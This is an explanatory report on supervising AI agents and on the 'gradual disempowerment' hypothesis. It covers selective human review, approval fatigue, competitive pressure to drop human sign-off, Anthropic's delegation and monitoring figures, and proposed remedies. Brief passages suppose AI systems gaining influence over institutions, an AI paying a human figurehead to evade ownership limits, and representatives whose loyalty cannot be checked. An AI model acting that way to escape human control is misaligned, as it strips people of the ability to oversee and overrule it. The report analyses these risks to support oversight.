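| Change | Hours of review | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 28 | 52 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see | 10 | 36 | 44 |
| The agent passes on 80% of its errors | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| People review every claim and still catch 70% | 200 | 56 | 24 |
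| People review every claim but catch only 14% | 200 | 11 | 69 |

Halving the agent's errors helps most for the same amount of review. It leaves almost as few errors as reviewing every claim, with 190 fewer hours of work. Improving the choice of claims to pass on to reviewers helps more than training the reviewers, because 40 errors never reach them, compared with 12 that they see but miss.

The last row uses the rounded catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with coding agents. Claims reviewers might do much better, but they would have to catch at least 35% of all errors to match the 28 errors that the smaller review corrects. An insurer that responds to a scandal by promising human review of every claim could therefore spend 20 times as much on review and correct fewer errors.

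The calculation leaves out errors that the reviewers introduce. The agent decided 160 of the 200 claims correctly. If reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of these, they create eight new errors, and the net improvement falls from 28 to 20.

A real insurer would not know most of these numbers. It would see the 28 corrections but not the 40 errors in claims its staff never looked at. To find some of them, staff could review 40 randomly chosen claims from the other 3,800 each day, which would take two more hours. Over ten working days, the sample would contain about four errors, and staff would catch about three. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but it would show that the agent was failing to pass on some of its errors, and what kind of errors they were.

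Such examples are most useful when they lead to a repair. If 20 of the 80 daily errors come from one outdated price list, replacing the list removes all 20, including those no reviewer would have seen.

### Approval fatigue, delay and paper compliance

All these measures take time. Ten hours of review is little more than one full-time job, so a single absence could leave claimants waiting, particularly if the system cannot act without approval. Writing a reason would double the work if it took another three minutes per claim. The insurer should therefore require reasons only where they might change a decision or help someone check it later.

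Companies can also reduce approval fatigue by limiting the damage an agent can do, so that fewer of its actions need approval. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without permission, but needs approval to change them or connect to a network, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. GovTech lets its developers run agents in an isolated environment, where some commands need no approval because they can do little damage. Tencent also lets users relax the settings for a project. This makes sense for a prototype, but it leaves part of the decision about what needs approval to people who are tired of being asked.

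The suggested measurements can encourage reviewers to meet targets without reviewing properly. Reviewers judged by response time can leave each request open for another minute without reading it, and those expected to reject more can turn down a few sound proposals. Speeki describes companies that have dashboards, exception reports and a procedure for raising problems, yet cannot supervise agents as fast as the agents work. Speeki sells compliance services, but its description also fits Knight Capital.

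There is little good data on what companies do in practice. Pellet, in *The 2026 AI Board Playbook*, reports a survey in which company directors named AI as their top priority for capital investment, their second most pressing concern and the area that boards most often overlook. Openlayer, which sells AI testing tools, cites a finding in *Agentic AI Risk* (2026) that only about a third of respondents rate themselves at level three or higher for strategy, governance and control of agents. Both results suggest that adoption is ahead of supervision, but neither shows whether companies could stop an agent or work without one.

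IMDA's own examples show that safeguards can be hard to apply consistently. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its departments and gives them access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. This seems to conflict with IMDA's advice to give each agent only the access it needs. The company is more careful with an agent that talks to the public, with employees screening incoming messages and the agent seeing only a limited set of data. But the internal agents choose that data, and Stability expects to stop screening messages as the public agent improves.

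## Competitive pressure to remove people from decisions

Every safeguard in the last section costs money or slows the work down. A company may think a safeguard is worth the cost and still give it up, because rivals that do without it can undercut its prices.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competitive pressure to replace people with AI could gradually reduce human influence over economies, states and culture. This could happen without a sudden takeover, and even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper warns that it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The argument is based on history and economics, and the paper reports no experiments of its own.

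### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that markets, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also steer them without trying to, because institutions need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, workers' pay has equalled about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumers do around 70% of the spending. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders.

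If AI systems do the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. The nearest existing comparison is a rentier state, whose government gets most of its money from sources such as oil and so can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without depending much on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have a similarly weak reason to listen to voters.

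Competition explains why people would hand over their roles. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that don't. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for software. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so an organisation could lose its fallback capacity before it has delegated anything.

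Losses in one area could then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Harmful cultural ideas have so far needed reasonably healthy human followers to spread them, but that limit would weaken if software could spread them instead. Some remedies only move the problem from one area to another. State support could replace lost wages, for example, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

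These premises need different kinds of evidence, and only some of them can be checked now.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Empirical, about the past | Historical research on taxes, armies and schools |
| AI can do most of the work that makes people necessary | Forecast | AI does some of it, mostly under supervision |
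| Institutions that need people less will serve them worse | Cause and effect | Oil states, an imperfect comparison |
| Competition rewards organisations that delegate | Empirical, market by market | Plausible where profits are thin, but with few direct measurements |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Cause and effect | Cases of lobbying, but none of a complete spiral |
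| The loss becomes permanent | Forecast | No direct evidence |

Norway shows why oil states are an imperfect comparison. It earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil came. Other established democracies might remain democratic too. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and the hypothesis is about states that would no longer need this.

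The hardest premise to support is that people's disempowerment would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish this. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show that people would lose meaningful influence and then every realistic way of getting it back. People who can still replace the system or revise its rules have not lost control, even if they have delegated a great deal.

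### A firm that keeps human sign-off

Suppose firms that let AI agents make all their decisions sell a standard order for £100 and spend £97 fulfilling it, a margin of 3%. Having a person sign off each decision adds 4%, or £3.88, to costs. Even if its managers are right that sign-off is wise, a firm that keeps it spends £100.88 on each order and loses 88p, because competition from its rivals stops it charging more than £100.

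If a rule instead requires every firm to keep people involved, they all have costs of £100.88, and the price rises to £104 if they keep the same margin. Customers pay 4% more and may buy a little less, but no firm loses business to a rival because it keeps people involved. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, requires competing platforms to have a human being decide on account closures.

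| | Cost per order | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm uses sign-off | £97.00 | £100 | £3.00 |
| One firm keeps it alone | £100.88 | £100 | −£0.88 |
| Every firm must keep it | £100.88 | £104 | £3.12 |
| Domestic firms must keep it, foreign rivals need not | £100.88 | £100 | −£0.88 |

The last row assumes that foreign rivals can supply the whole market at £100. The government could apply its rule to everything sold in the country, but its inspectors would struggle to find out how foreign factories make decisions. A £4 tariff on each imported order could instead protect domestic firms at home, but their exports would still compete with rivals charging £100 abroad. Ride-hailing is easier to regulate because a company that serves passengers in Amsterdam has to operate there.

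The example leaves out the errors that sign-off prevents. If those errors would cost the firm more than £3.88 per order on average, the firm that keeps sign-off has lower costs. This incentive is weaker when errors are rare and very large, like Knight Capital's, because a cheaper rival may take a careful firm's customers years before it suffers such an error itself. It is also weaker when errors harm outsiders, as Horizon's harmed subpostmasters, because the firm does not bear those costs unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

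The pressure also depends on how many decisions a firm reviews. At the same cost per review, signing off only the riskiest 5% of orders would cost an average of about 19p per order and leave a profit of £2.81. Competition therefore puts far more pressure on firms to abandon universal approval than selective review. The insurance example in the last section suggests that selective review may also catch more errors.

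Excessive delegation can happen without competition, and competition is not always strong enough to cause it. The Australian government had no competitor when it removed officials from debt decisions to save money. OpenAI paused training for weeks while its rivals carried on. However, Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about the long run, so a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence against it.

### How far delegation has gone

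Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from a single company. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Lead" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

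Anthropic measured all this itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. An earlier review by METR (2026) concluded that the survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report showed little about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. That review did not cover the new index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which could make the index easier to check.

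The index measures who does the work, not how closely people supervise it. Mint's monitoring figures give more information about supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic's monitoring therefore already relies on software to decide which cases people review, although staff also see agents' work in the course of their own jobs.

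The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Suppose a new feature takes eight days to write and two to review. Dropping the review would save a fifth of the time. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the same two days of review take up two-thirds of the time, and a company that dropped them would finish three times as fast. The review takes no longer than before, but keeping it now slows the company down much more in relative terms.

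The best recent source on a wider range of companies is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling up AI agents (annual revenue of $1 billion or more) | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisations scaling up AI agents | 22% | 22% |
| All respondents who credit AI with some effect on operating profit | About 37% | 37% |

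The respondents described their own organisations, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. A company counts as "scaling" agents even if it is doing so in only one business function, and no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any given function. IT, knowledge management and software engineering had the highest shares. The survey did not establish how many of these agents act without approval.

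Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that when businesses connected their own software to Claude, 77% of uses were automation, meaning that the user handed over a task instead of working through it with the model. The share was about 50% in the Claude chat service. These figures cover one supplier's early customers, and many of the tasks were coding or office work that involves no authority over anyone.

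The flat profit figure in the McKinsey survey is weak evidence about whether companies gain an advantage by delegating, because in a competitive market the savings go to customers through lower prices. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported cost reductions there, mostly of 10% or less. Savings of that size could determine which firms survive in a market with margins of 3%, though they would not transform a software company.

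In 2026, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year. But the share who had expected this in 2025 was about twice the share who later reported that it had happened.

### Whether institutions serve people now

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but thinks they are too generous about the present. He writes that existing systems are "rather terrible rather often" at satisfying people's preferences. He thinks they work well enough because rich societies can absorb a great deal of bad management.

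A critique posted on a discussion forum in 2026 argues that the public's ability to understand problems, and institutions' ability to correct them, had declined before anyone delegated much to AI. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy, for example, rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), which the critique also cites, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If the critique is right, a plan that relies on voters and regulators to notice and respond to the loss of influence starts from a false assumption.

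Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer this critique, because they claim only that institutions satisfy people's wishes to some degree, and that AI threatens to reduce that degree. But American institutions needed people's work throughout the years that Gilens and Page studied. If those institutions ignored the majority anyway, needing people's work protects people less than their theory implies, and losing that protection would matter less. It would still matter for basic interests such as food, health and physical safety, which a government that needs workers can't neglect for long.

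### Owners, voters and AI representatives

Another objection is that people will own the AI systems and can tell them what to do. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper this way. Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, saying it is not obvious that people have lost any economic power if they own and operate all the AIs.

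Ownership gives people formal authority, but the rest of the argument is about real authority. thezvi expects many owners to let their AI systems act autonomously because this is more efficient, and expects that owners who don't will lose out. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company board that changes direction against its AI's advice. The share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board keeps all its legal powers but will hesitate to use them again.

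This reply is convincing about individual companies, which can go bankrupt, but less so about voters. A parliament that overrules an AI adviser may make its country poorer, but no rival can quickly take over its voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push states to delegate too. That pressure usually acts more slowly, which gives voters more time to change course.

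Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Legal ownership did not preserve its influence. But the decline took generations and many of the families stayed rich, so their fate resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but gradually stop mattering to how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The aristocracy's decline does not show that the milder outcome leads to the worse one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated", although it says a version with partly misaligned AI deserves some consideration.

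AI could also work for people who lack the time or expertise to defend their own interests. A loyal AI representative might read every proposed regulation and object on its owner's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such representatives among their remedies. 80,000 Hours gives a broader reason for optimism, that advanced AI will help people solve the problem if they avoid the other dangers first.

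Duvenaud answers in the interview that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly loyal. In the market with 3% margins, for example, every firm's AI would correctly advise it to drop human sign-off, because any firm that was alone in keeping it would lose money. Yet all the owners might prefer a market in which every firm kept it. AI representatives might solve this problem if they could negotiate a binding agreement among all the firms, but somebody would still have to enforce it, including against firms abroad. The owners would also need some way to check that their representatives were loyal, even though they would be relying on them because they could not follow the details themselves.

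Human judgement may also stay valuable, in which case institutions will go on needing people. Fortune (2026) quotes Cowen as saying in May that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs. The research on human reviewers gives some support to the idea that people will remain useful, since they improved results where they knew things the software did not.

But employment and wages are poor tests of the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Good wages in 2026 are compatible with both this model and Cowen's view. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes can also have a secure job without deciding anything. A better test would be who can overrule the systems, and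 how often they do so successfully.

### Policy myopia and lost capacity

The hypothesis does not explain in detail how a government would lose the ability to take decisions back. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that the cause is policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo assumes a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In this scenario, AI systems that select information that attracts attention make each crisis seem more urgent, and officials delegate more because deliberation looks slow. Experts on long-term problems move to emergency work or leave, and after some years nobody remains who could challenge the AI's recommendations. Meanwhile, the systems still apply the values that people gave them decades earlier.

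Sahoo turns the loss of expertise into an equation. If C is an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions and D is the share of decisions it delegates, then each year

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α).

Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss of capacity caused by delegation, at 8%, and α, the further annual loss when the capacity goes unused, at 9%. An institution that delegates everything and never practises would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 16% after ten years and 6% after fifteen. Sahoo concludes that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and that ordinary safeguards such as formal rights to contest decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

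These dates depend on the chosen numbers. With lower values for both losses, Sahoo's own estimate becomes 40 to 50 years, and with higher values it becomes 8 to 12. The equation also has no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can only stay level or fall, whereas a real ministry can hire people. The model therefore describes what would happen if nobody rebuilt expertise, without establishing that this will be the case.

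Sahoo's check against real data makes a more basic error by misstating prevention's share of US federal spending. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was only about 6% of the total. Even correct figures would describe budgets from before governments delegated much to AI.

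The idea of declining capacity is still useful, because Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem on a small scale after its layoffs. Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which people accept further delegation because there is a formal right to object, even though objections almost never succeed. Uber's symbolic reviews of closed accounts carried a similar risk.

### Proposed remedies

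Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to start by measuring human influence. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how hard laws have become for people to understand. Anthropic's index is an early version of such a measure for one company's research. A national version would need companies to report how often people overrule their AI systems, and few now publish this.

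They also propose limits on AI in important roles. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ability to own assets or take part in markets. thezvi objects that such rules would be expensive and hard to enforce across borders, and that an AI could pay a person to act as its figurehead. As with the directors on Sark, courts would have to look beyond the person named on the documents.

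A tax on revenue from AI could support people's incomes and subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the earlier example, a subsidy of £3.88 per order would let a firm keep human sign-off and earn its usual £3 even if its rivals did not keep it. thezvi favours such a tax in principle but asks how a government would tell AI revenue from other revenue once AI contributes to nearly everything. The tax would also make the state depend on AI profits, which is the dependence Kulveit and colleagues fear.

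Proposals to counter that danger by strengthening democratic bodies include faster and more representative decision-making, better forecasting, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs remain understandable to people. Kulveit and colleagues warn against simply giving voters more direct power, because AI may also shape what voters want. Sahoo would instead accept intentional inefficiency. Under Sahoo's proposal, constitutions would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. An organisation that rehearses working without its AI agent accepts the same kind of inefficiency on a smaller scale.

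Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that these remedies would be enough. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and because countries without limits may become the most powerful. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions will not stop it. But they believe that people can still intervene. thezvi is more pessimistic, and argues that if governments can't agree to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to agree to restrain its use in every company and ministry.
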